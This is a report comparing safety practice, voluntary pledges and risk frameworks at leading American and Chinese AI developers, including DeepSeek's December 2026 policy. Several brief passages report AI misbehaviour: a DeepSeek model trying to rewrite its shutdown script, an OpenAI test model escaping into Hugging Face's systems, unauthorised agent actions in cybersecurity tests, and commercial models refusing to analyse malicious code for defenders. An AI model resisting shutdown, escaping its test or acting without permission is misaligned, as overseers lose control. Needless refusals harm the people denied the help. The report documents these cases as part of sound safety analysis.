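# Safety practice at leading Chinese and American AI companies: culture, incentives and voluntary commitments

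## The companies and what counts as safety practice

A small number of companies in the United States and China, usually called frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software, carry out research and answer questions for large numbers of people, but the same abilities could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Many researchers and some of the companies' leaders also worry about loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

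Safety practice is what a company does about such dangers. Much of it rests on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make, so it varies a good deal among companies within each country as well as between the two. Comparing practice across the two countries is difficult because the Chinese word for safety has a wider meaning than the English one, and because many Chinese companies give their models away for download while most American ones sell access.

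### Fourteen companies

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer can publish the weights for download (open weights) or keep them on its own machines and let customers use the model through an app or programming interface (a hosted service).

| Company | Ownership | Main form of release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, on Nasdaq since November 2026 | Hosted service (Claude) |
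| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Hosted service (ChatGPT and the GPT models); two open-weight models in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, Google's listed parent | Hosted service (Gemini); open weights for the smaller Gemma models |
| Meta | Listed company under Mark Zuckerberg's voting control | Open weights for the Llama models; hosted service for Muse Spark (2026) |
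| xAI | Part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, on the stock market since June 2026 | Hosted service (Grok); open weights for some older versions |
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng holds about two-thirds | Open weights, plus a hosted service |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Listed e-commerce and cloud group | Open weights for many Qwen models; hosted service only for some of the strongest |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | On the Hong Kong exchange since January 2026 | Open weights (GLM), plus a hosted service |
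| Moonshot | Start-up with Alibaba and Tencent among its investors | Open weights (Kimi), plus a hosted service |
| MiniMax | On the Hong Kong exchange since January 2026 | Open weights for its main text models, plus hosted services |
| ByteDance | Privately held group behind the video app Douyin | Hosted service (Doubao); open weights for some smaller models |
| Tencent | Listed games and messaging group | Hosted service inside its own apps; open weights for several Hunyuan models |
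| Baidu | Listed search company | Hosted service (Ernie); open weights for the Ernie 4.5 family |
| StepFun | Shanghai start-up with Tencent and state funds among its investors | Open weights for several Step models, plus a hosted service |

As a first approximation, American companies keep their models closed and Chinese companies release theirs openly, which is how Hall (2026) describes the field in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Hall cites a count from Mozilla in which seven of the ten models developers used most on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter serves developers who compare models, and most people who use ChatGPT never use it. The split is not exact, since Alibaba has kept some models closed. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), field notes from the World Artificial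 Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, reports that leaders of Chinese labs described this as a business decision.

### Four layers of practice

Safety practice can be divided into four layers: tests before release, safeguards in use, research on future risks, and the power to stop a release. To illustrate all four, suppose a company called Alder has just finished training a model called Heron.

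Alder's testers spend six weeks running dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what Heron could do if someone misused it. They ask it to help a biology student grow a dangerous pathogen, and they have it attack a copy of a bank's network. One evaluation shows, worryingly, that Heron is far better than the previous model at finding flaws in network software.

Alder then adds safeguards for when people use Heron. Engineers train the model to refuse requests for help with attacks, and they put a second, smaller model in front of it to block suspicious requests. Staff look for and suspend accounts that repeatedly probe this filter. Security firms that verify their identity get a version with fewer restrictions.

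A research team at the same company is not involved in the launch. It studies whether models learn to behave well only when they are being tested, and how people could supervise a system that does the work better than they can. Its findings this month will not change Heron, but they might matter a great deal for the model two generations later.

Finally, someone has to decide when to launch. The head of testing wants three more weeks because of the network result, but the sales department has promised customers a date. Alder's rules require a risk committee to approve the launch, though the chief executive can overrule it. Alder could therefore launch on the promised date even if it has the best testers in the industry.

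Ownership matters in that last layer, where Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects and can remove a majority of the board. A special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a sound governance body than an AI safety body.

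OpenAI has the same legal form. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported the company's first step towards a listing in June and described it as still "technically under the control of a nonprofit". It is unclear how much this form restrains either company. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's structure leaves it wide leeway in measuring its own benefit to society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026). One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

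Liang Wenfeng has formal control of DeepSeek. After a funding round of about 105.5 billion yuan (nearly $16 billion) in the autumn of 2026, he held about 67% of the company directly and indirectly, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). The 31 new investors bought into a holding partnership that Liang controls and have no voting rights, as 郑 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. Graylin and colleagues call DeepSeek "partially state-owned", which is accurate but could easily suggest too large a state stake. State capital supplied a reported 27% of the round, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*, and the partnership owns about 17% of the company, so the state-backed share from that round is under 5%, without votes. The one exception to the no-votes rule is a national AI fund, which invested about 980 million yuan outside Liang's partnership in the first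 round in June. The government can also influence DeepSeek informally without owning shares, because it licenses the company's products and can restrict its exports.

### What anquan covers

The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers in the field use "safety" mostly for accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" for protection against deliberate attack. In official Chinese usage, anquan also covers the control of political content.

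The clearest example is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025. Its drafters gave it the English title "Basic security requirements", but the translators chose "safety", judging that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted it. Providers must sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90% of the model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 types of risk the standard lists. The standard also includes common security rules, such as regular inspection of the model for backdoors.

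The first items on the list of 31 are violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability", as the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and propaganda, noted in 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. In a set of sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard, advocacy of human rights can count as a threat to state power. In an earlier draft standard on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, "safety and security" also covers both people's physical safety and the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule, according to a summary by CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the draft.

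A "safety test" in China may measure something very different from one in the United States. The China Media Project asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek returned stock text about the government's support for ethnic cultures and named no programme. Alibaba's model named some but added official talking points. The sample questions imply that the stock text is the safe answer, whereas an American tester would more likely mark it as a needless refusal or as censorship. A pass rate alone is also of limited use because the 90% threshold pools all 31 risks, so a score of 97% does not show whether a model failed on insults or on explosives.

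Spending and staff numbers can mislead in the same way. Suppose Alder and a Chinese rival each report 200 people working on safety, or anquan. At the rival, 150 of them might be removing political and illegal material from training data and checking outputs for it. This work is laborious. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes filtering at several stages before a data set complies. Perhaps 20 of the 200 test for help with weapons or for loss of control. Alder's number needs the same scrutiny, because American companies also count people who work on fraud, harassment and child protection as safety staff. That work is valuable but has very little bearing on whether Heron can attack a bank. The totals can be meaningfully compared only if both companies break them down by task.

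The meaning of "safety" is also shifting in China. In the July field notes, Alvin Wang Graylin reports that contacts close to the regulators still understood safety as security and information control, that labs generally treated it as a compliance obligation, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. In the same collection, Paul Triolo saw a "major evolution in thinking" since the previous year's conference and pointed to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institute that now treats safety as an engineering problem. The two accounts are consistent if research institutes moved before companies. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a risk policy that lists loss of control as one of four main risks, along with cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and harmful manipulation, so Graylin's description of the labs no longer applies to all of them.

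### Why open weights and hosted services need different safeguards

If Alder sells Heron as a hosted service, most of the safeguards are outside the model. The filter, account checks and monitoring all run on Alder's machines, and Alder can tighten them the day after launch or withdraw Heron altogether. If Alder publishes the weights, those safeguards don't come with them. Anyone with enough computing power can then run Heron without a filter or monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and Alder cannot recall the copies.

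Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, found that the same DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Testing only the hosted version therefore reveals little about how the model behaves when someone downloads it and runs it without those guardrails.

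Behaviour that a developer trains into a model's weights stays with the model wherever it is run, at least until someone trains it out. When the China Media Project put its question about Uyghurs to DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, outside DeepSeek's own service, the model still gave the Chinese government's official line.

A company that publishes its weights has to do most of its safety work before release. Testers have to examine the model without external safeguards, and ideally also versions with the refusals removed, since someone else will soon remove them. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less to unlock. The power to stop a release matters more, because the company has only one chance to use it. DeepSeek's policy follows this reasoning. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), the company will assess hosted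 and open releases separately and test every candidate for open release without the hosted service's guardrails. Approval for the hosted service does not carry over to the weights.

Hosted safeguards can also block defenders when filters cannot distinguish them from attackers. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hall reports that Hugging Face's staff first turned to commercial American models to analyse the malicious code, but the models refused to analyse some of it. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

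### What an outsider can see

Nobody outside Alder sees all four layers at once. A pledge Alder signed shows what the company was willing to promise in public, though others may have drafted the wording. Its safety framework sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it would do about them, but doesn't show whether anyone followed those rules as a launch date approached. Disclosures are incomplete because Alder chooses which tests to report, and a company that reports none may have run some in private.

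Each kind of evidence about a company's safety practice has limits. Staff numbers depend on who counts as safety staff. When Alder's chief executive talks about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, the remarks may be tailored to the investors and regulators who are listening. Employees and visitors have the closest view of safety culture, the shared habits that decide how people notice and report risk, but each sees only part of the company, and former employees may have a grievance or a confidentiality agreement. Outside tests cover only a particular version of Heron in a particular setting. Laws and markets can explain why Alder is careful, but not how careful it would be if they changed.

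A decision that costs a company money is better evidence of its safety practice than a page of principles, because it is harder to fake. For example, a company might delay a model for three weeks over a safety concern and lose a customer as a result. Such cases are rare, though, and companies have an incentive to publicize the ones that make them look good. A delay for safety can also look the same to outsiders as a delay because the model was not ready.

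## The pledges companies signed together and whether they kept them

Twelve of the fourteen companies have signed at least one of two joint pledges on AI safety. The Seoul Commitments, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, date from a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in May 2024. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), issued the AIIA Commitments that December. Some American developers have since signed a European Union code of practice and a declaration called the Paris Call, but no Chinese developer was on the published list of signatories for either.

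### Who signed and when

| Company | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments | EU code (August 2025) | Paris Call (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 (as Google) | No | Yes (as Google) | No |
| Meta | May 2024 | No | No | No |
| xAI | May 2024 | No | Safety chapter only | No |
| Z.ai (then Zhipu) | May 2024 | December 2024 | No | No |
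| MiniMax | February 2025 | December 2024 | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent | No | December 2024 | No | No |
| ByteDance | No | December 2024 (through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine) | No | No |
| Moonshot, StepFun | No | No | No | No |

Sixteen companies initially agreed to the Seoul Commitments, and Zhipu was the only Chinese one. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. On 7 February 2025, days before a follow-up summit in Paris, the UK government added more companies to the pledge's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese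 companies MiniMax and 01.AI. That made twenty signatories, three of them Chinese.

Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* reported that seventeen Chinese companies signed the AIIA Commitments on 24 December 2024. They included Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, which have now signed both pledges. Moonshot and StepFun are not on the published AIIA list, but it covers only the first signatories, so either could have joined later.

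### What the two texts require

The full wording of each pledge is in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs and a list of current best practices that signatories also promise to follow. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) has six commitments. Both include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

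| Subject | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain the choice, and monitor how close a model comes | Define "realistic" risk baselines |
| Red-teaming | By insiders and outsiders, for severe and novel threats | By dedicated experts, before every release or update |
| Promise to halt | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | None |
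| Organisation | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Name a responsible leader and set up specialised teams |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework, report on how the company carries it out, and explain any role for outsiders | Disclose safety measures and each model's capabilities, uses, limits and risks |
| Security | Protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders | Protect training and user data, run penetration tests, plan for incidents |
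| Research | Study the risks of frontier models to society | Study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and share the findings |
| Open weights | Nothing specific | Take "appropriate" safety measures |

The Seoul and AIIA commitments differ most on thresholds and halting. If Alder, the imaginary company with the new model Heron, had signed at Seoul, it would have to write down which test results it would find intolerable. It would also have promised not to launch Heron if the model produced such results and no safeguard brought the risk down. Under the AIIA Commitments, Alder would set a baseline but would not have promised any particular action if Heron failed to meet it. The UK government stressed the promise to halt in its May 2024 press release and noted that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had also made it.

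The promise is weaker than it looks because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. A company that sets a very high threshold may never have to stop anything.

The red-teaming clauses also differ in what testers should look for. AIIA signatories prioritize a model's general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Such tests mostly check whether the product works reliably, so a company could meet the clause in full without running a dangerous-capability evaluation.

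The AIIA Commitments are firmer than the Seoul text in some places. An outsider can check whether a company has named a safety leader, as the AIIA text provides, but would struggle to say what counts as "sufficient resources" under the Seoul text. Only the AIIA Commitments deal with open-source releases, where most of these Chinese companies compete. They also cover data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful material into the training data. Protecting weights from theft appears only in the Seoul text, and matters most to companies that keep their weights secret. The AIIA text also omits commitments to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, reward outsiders who report flaws, and explain what part outsiders play in assessing risk.

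The Seoul commitments are loosely worded in places. Signatories must explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so a company could comply by stating that no outsiders were involved. Signatories should consider independent evaluators' results "as appropriate", and they can withhold commercially sensitive information. The AIIA text has fewer such exceptions, but its duties are vaguer, so signatories have less need of them.

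### Who kept the Seoul promise

One Seoul promise is easy to check. Every signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks which have done so. Twelve of the twenty had published one by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

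Nine of those twelve are American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Magic. The other three are Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, names six signatories that had published nothing: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, the French company Mistral, the American company Inflection, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

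By this count, nine of the eleven American signatories kept the promise, as did three of the six from other countries, but none of the three Chinese signatories did. Three companies are too few to say much about China as a whole, and companies elsewhere, including Mistral and Inflection, also failed. Still, all three Chinese companies made a specific public promise and did not keep it. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers written after the Shanghai AI conference of July 2025, also concluded that the Chinese signatories had missed their commitment, and called compliance elsewhere patchy.

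Sources disagree about whether Zhipu (Z.ai) has published a safety framework. *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a table compiled in November 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, lists the company's framework as published and its implementation as in progress. A month later, METR did not count Z.ai as having published one. METR had also declined to count IBM's summary because it was not a framework for severe risks, and it may have excluded whatever Z.ai had published for the same reason.

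The signatories also promised more than publishing a framework. In February 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original sixteen, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the commitment (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025)). METR's undated list still marks xAI's document as a draft. By November xAI was telling the Future of Life Institute, in answer to a survey, that it had put most of its framework into practice. The following July the institute gave xAI a failing overall grade in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

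These counts stop at the end of 2025. Since then, American companies have revised their frameworks, and DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul commitments, has published its risk policy.

### How the Chinese signatories reported back

The AIIA Commitments had no publication deadline. However, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT that runs the alliance's secretariat, asked signatories to send details of their implementation by 15 March 2025. According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked about the structure of their safety teams and the data sets they used for safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and cited the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic as references.

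In July 2025, seven months after signing, DeepSeek and other large signatories disclosed through CAICT how they had carried out the commitments. The companies chose what to report about themselves, and their accounts don't show whether the measures worked. The Seoul text, by contrast, doesn't assign any organisation to collect such accounts.

A dispute arose the same month over whether DeepSeek had backed away from the pledge. On 26 July, CAICT and several research institutions presented an expanded version at the Shanghai conference, under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association. AI Frontiers called this a "second round" of commitments and said DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". The objection is that this was only the alliance's plan for future work, which no company had yet had a chance to sign.

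The published evidence seems to support the objection. The expanded text, which ITHome carried on 30 July, opens by saying that members of the association are launching the commitments. Concordia AI lists universities, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks as the association's founding members, but no companies. The published text has no list of company signatories either. CAICT said it would work with "signatory companies" on implementation, but that could mean the original seventeen. Unless a separate list exists, we can infer very little about DeepSeek from its absence.

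The changes in wording may matter more than the missing name. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, and the sixth now includes preventing the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. But the sixth no longer mentions "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, the closest the 2024 text came to addressing loss of control. The expanded version therefore reflects American concerns about misuse better than the 2024 text did, but reflects those about control less well.

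### Do the same words mean the same thing?

Singer read the AIIA Commitments in January 2025 as evidence of "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in the two countries. The AIIA and Seoul texts both cover red-teaming, transparency and internal structures for safety, and some of the language is identical, so Singer concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one. China had done something similar in 2023, when it launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Singer argued that China often starts with a domestic version of an idea because policies need Chinese roots to keep their legitimacy at home.

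Singer also acknowledged that the Seoul text is built around red lines and the Chinese text is not, and suggested that Beijing did not want to appear to overregulate a sector it was counting on for growth. But Singer overstated the similarity on red-teaming by describing both pledges as aimed at finding severe threats, when only the Seoul pledge is.

The China Media Project replied that the shared vocabulary is misleading. Ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to the national safety standard for generative AI, which was in progress by February 2024, so the companies knew about it when they signed the pledge in December. Red-teaming under the standard means running its bank of test questions, many of them political. The project reads the pledge as a Party-led initiative that puts political security first.

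This is good evidence of what the companies must do by law, but weaker evidence about the pledge. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued the standard, while CAICT belongs to a different ministry. CAICT cited OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of risk evaluation, and their frameworks do not concern Chinese political content. A company can also run both kinds of test. But under the AIIA wording, a company could count its compulsory political testing as red-teaming and do nothing more, and the text alone is not enough to tell which companies do this.

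Singer's hope for the Paris summit was that more Chinese firms would join the Seoul Commitments and publish frameworks, which Singer wrote would revive voluntary commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI did join, but neither had published a framework by December 2025.

### The EU code and the Paris Call

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it to help companies meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the law still applies to it. Signing the code is weaker evidence of goodwill than signing at Seoul, because it gives companies a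 simpler way to show that they obey the law. No Chinese companies were on the list, which may reflect how much business they do in Europe more than their attitude to safety.

The Paris Call came out of a meeting hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration was still open to new endorsements, which explains the additions but not Sakana AI's absence. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the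 US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

Developers who signed the declaration promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise covers only operations "within their control", so it excludes copies that other people have downloaded. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, a technique for removing a model's refusals, and the importance of addressing it. They agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. It sets no shared risk limits or deadlines, so it is weaker on halting and on dates than the text companies signed at Seoul two and a half years earlier, but it is more explicit about loss of control and about sharing reports of serious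 incidents.

### What makes a pledge bind

No court can enforce the Seoul or AIIA Commitments. Four features could still give such a pledge some force: precise wording, a deadline, a check by someone outside the company, and consequences for breaking it. The scores below rate the texts as written, with 0 for a feature that is absent, 1 for partly present and 2 for clearly present.

| Feature | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments |
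|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 1 |
| Deadline | 2 | 0 |
| Outside check | 1 | 0 |
| Cost for breach | 0 | 0 |

Both texts set some specific requirements and leave others to the signatory. The Seoul text specifies what a company's framework has to contain, but the company can choose its own thresholds. AIIA signatories have to appoint a safety leader but can decide what a realistic baseline is.

Zhipu and Mistral can be said to have broken a promise mainly because the Seoul pledge had a deadline. The AIIA Commitments set no deadlines, so the same can't be said of DeepSeek or Alibaba under them, and a vague pledge can thus leave a company with a cleaner record than a precise one. CAICT's request for details by 15 March 2025 partly made up for the missing deadline, and counting it would raise the AIIA score for deadlines to 1.

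The Seoul Commitments earn a point for outside checks because they include external red-teaming and because anyone can read a published framework, but they do not appoint anyone to verify what companies report. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied an earlier set of American promises and concluded that companies should proactively disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify. Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made a similar call in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. The article cited a report from Britain's AI Security Institute, which had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cybersecurity tests. Both companies had signed the Seoul Commitments, but nobody could have learned of these actions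 from their signatures. CAICT has said it will use testing and verification as well as disclosure, which would be a real outside check if it published the results.

Neither text sets a penalty for breaking it. Mistral still had no framework at the end of 2025, and the following November it signed the Paris Call alongside companies that had kept their commitments. In China, companies that ignore the pledge may face informal consequences. Singer notes that MIIT's backing gives the AIIA Commitments extra weight, and that recommendations from AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 contributed to later Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company therefore has some reason to treat the pledge as an early draft of regulation, even though it scores lower on paper.

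## The companies' own safety frameworks compared

In December 2026, DeepSeek published the most detailed safety framework known from a Chinese developer, although it had not signed the Seoul commitments. American companies published theirs earlier and have rewritten them several times. DeepSeek decides how strictly to treat a model partly by comparing it with rivals' models. American companies have also made some promises depend on competitors, mostly while loosening earlier commitments to pause.

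### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

DeepSeek's 12-page document is a public summary of an internal framework, according to the Beijing News' *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026). The company posted it in its website's Transparency Center on the evening of 3 December. The Shanghai news site Guancha, working from copies saved by social media users, reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the file was gone from the site the next day. Guancha gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting the text or withdrawing it, so it is uncertain whether the rules are in force.

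The policy covers four kinds of risk:

- Cyberattacks on a large scale.
- Chemical and biological risks, meaning help with any stage from designing a weapon to using it.
- Harmful manipulation, through persuasion or deception, of large groups or of people who make important decisions.
- Loss of control, which for DeepSeek includes self-replication, power-seeking, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and models that build or improve other AI systems on their own.

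DeepSeek's evaluators first establish what a model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. As 刘 explains, DeepSeek treats a model that is merely able to deceive people differently from one that also tends to. This distinction is useful for a hosted service but less reassuring for open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to change its tendencies.

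The evaluators then place the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the world's leading hosted models.

| Tier | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without the service's filters, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
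| L3 | At least as strong as the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

A red line is a level of risk the company says it will not accept, and the safety margin is the gap between that line and the risk remaining after safeguards. DeepSeek assigns a model a separate tier for each risk area, regardless of its overall ranking, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reports. A model with mediocre overall scores could therefore be L3 for cyberattacks. Since a developer can't release a model's weights for biology while withholding them for hacking, the riskiest area in effect decides whether they are released.

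The L3 restriction applies to weights, so DeepSeek could still offer an L3 model through its app or programming interface if it judged the risk of hosting it acceptable. ChinaTechNews points out that overseas users might then have access to DeepSeek's best models only as a hosted service, which is how most American companies already sell theirs.

DeepSeek also promises not to proceed with any release whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable. It could pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to Phoenix Tech's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). This is a commitment to halt, but DeepSeek decides what risk is acceptable. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. An outsider could see that DeepSeek had released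 an L3 model but could not check whether the safety margin was large enough.

### Who decides, and what happens after a release

DeepSeek has set up an AI science and technology ethics committee with at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management, safety, legal, policy, model development, product and operations, and can invite outside experts. The committee oversees the policy, considers major revisions and receives reports of risk assessments and serious incidents.

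Its approval is required to publish weights at L2 or above. The accounts are less clear about whether hosted models need it too. Zhidongxi's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), the fullest press account of the policy, lists approval among the general conditions for L2, while 刘 and the Beijing News mention it only for open weights.

The committee involves people other than the model's developers in the decision, and DeepSeek separates its evaluation teams from the teams that manage releases. But every regular member works for the company, and some come from departments that may want an early launch. There is no mention of an outside vote or appeal in the published accounts. Liang Wenfeng also controls the company, so it is doubtful that the committee could hold up a release Liang wanted.

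For each risk, DeepSeek's staff must record how severe and how likely the harm would be, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and what the model adds to existing danger. They must consider both its marginal contribution (the extra harm this one release could make possible) and its cumulative contribution. The cumulative contribution matters because many releases that each add little danger can together add a lot.

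DeepSeek promises to check and filter its training data and to train the model to behave safely. At L2 it must give priority to measures that still work after release. DeepSeek also says that its licence and acceptable-use terms will cover the harms in the policy, but it publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use software for almost any purpose. To prohibit harmful uses, it would need separate terms or a different licence, and criminals might ignore either.

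Every new general-purpose model should come with a model card, a short document describing it. The card must confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, list the risk areas covered, summarise the results (including any from outside testers), and give the reasons for the release decision. These cards could become the most useful part of the policy for outsiders, because the first one for an L2 or L3 model will show how much detail DeepSeek is willing to give.

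After releasing a model, DeepSeek plans to follow public reports and research about it and to accept complaints through a published contact. It also plans to reassess its models at important stages of training and deployment and for major updates. If safety scores fall unexpectedly, staff will look for the cause and change the training data or methods. For models with open weights, those changes can improve only later versions.

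### The red lines DeepSeek cites

DeepSeek's red-line analysis draws on version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published. The framework, whose first version appeared in July 2025, guides developers through identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing and evaluating the results, adding safeguards and organising oversight.

That first version uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as limits. If a model is below the yellow line, it is in the green zone and developers can go ahead with routine precautions. If it is between the lines, it needs stronger safeguards and closer control. If it is beyond the red line, developers should suspend development or deployment until the risk comes down. The thresholds are based on the harm a model could cause, regardless of what competitors are selling.

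Version 2.0 has five types of red line across the four risk areas DeepSeek uses, according to Guancha. Each combines the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the capabilities that make the harm possible.

Suppose Alder applied this to Heron. The capability is Heron's ability to find flaws in network software, and the threat source is a criminal group that wants to rob banks. The setting is either Alder's hosted service or a copy of Heron on the group's own computers, so the same capability might cross the red line in one setting but not the other.

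Concordia AI, which helped write DeepSeek's red lines, also assessed the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, and Concordia published the results on 25 November, Zhidongxi reports. Using one organisation for both makes the assessment consistent with the red lines, but a tester with a different method might notice dangers that the shared method misses.

The main weakness is that DeepSeek's tiers require the red-line analysis only at L2 and L3, so a model is exempt if it is weaker than one people can already download.

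### A worked example with Heron

Suppose Alder adopts DeepSeek's tiers and gives Heron a cyberattack test scored out of 100. Heron scores 72, between the strongest open-weight model at 60 and the best hosted model at 80, so it is L2. Alder must therefore carry out a red-line analysis and get its committee's approval before publishing the weights.

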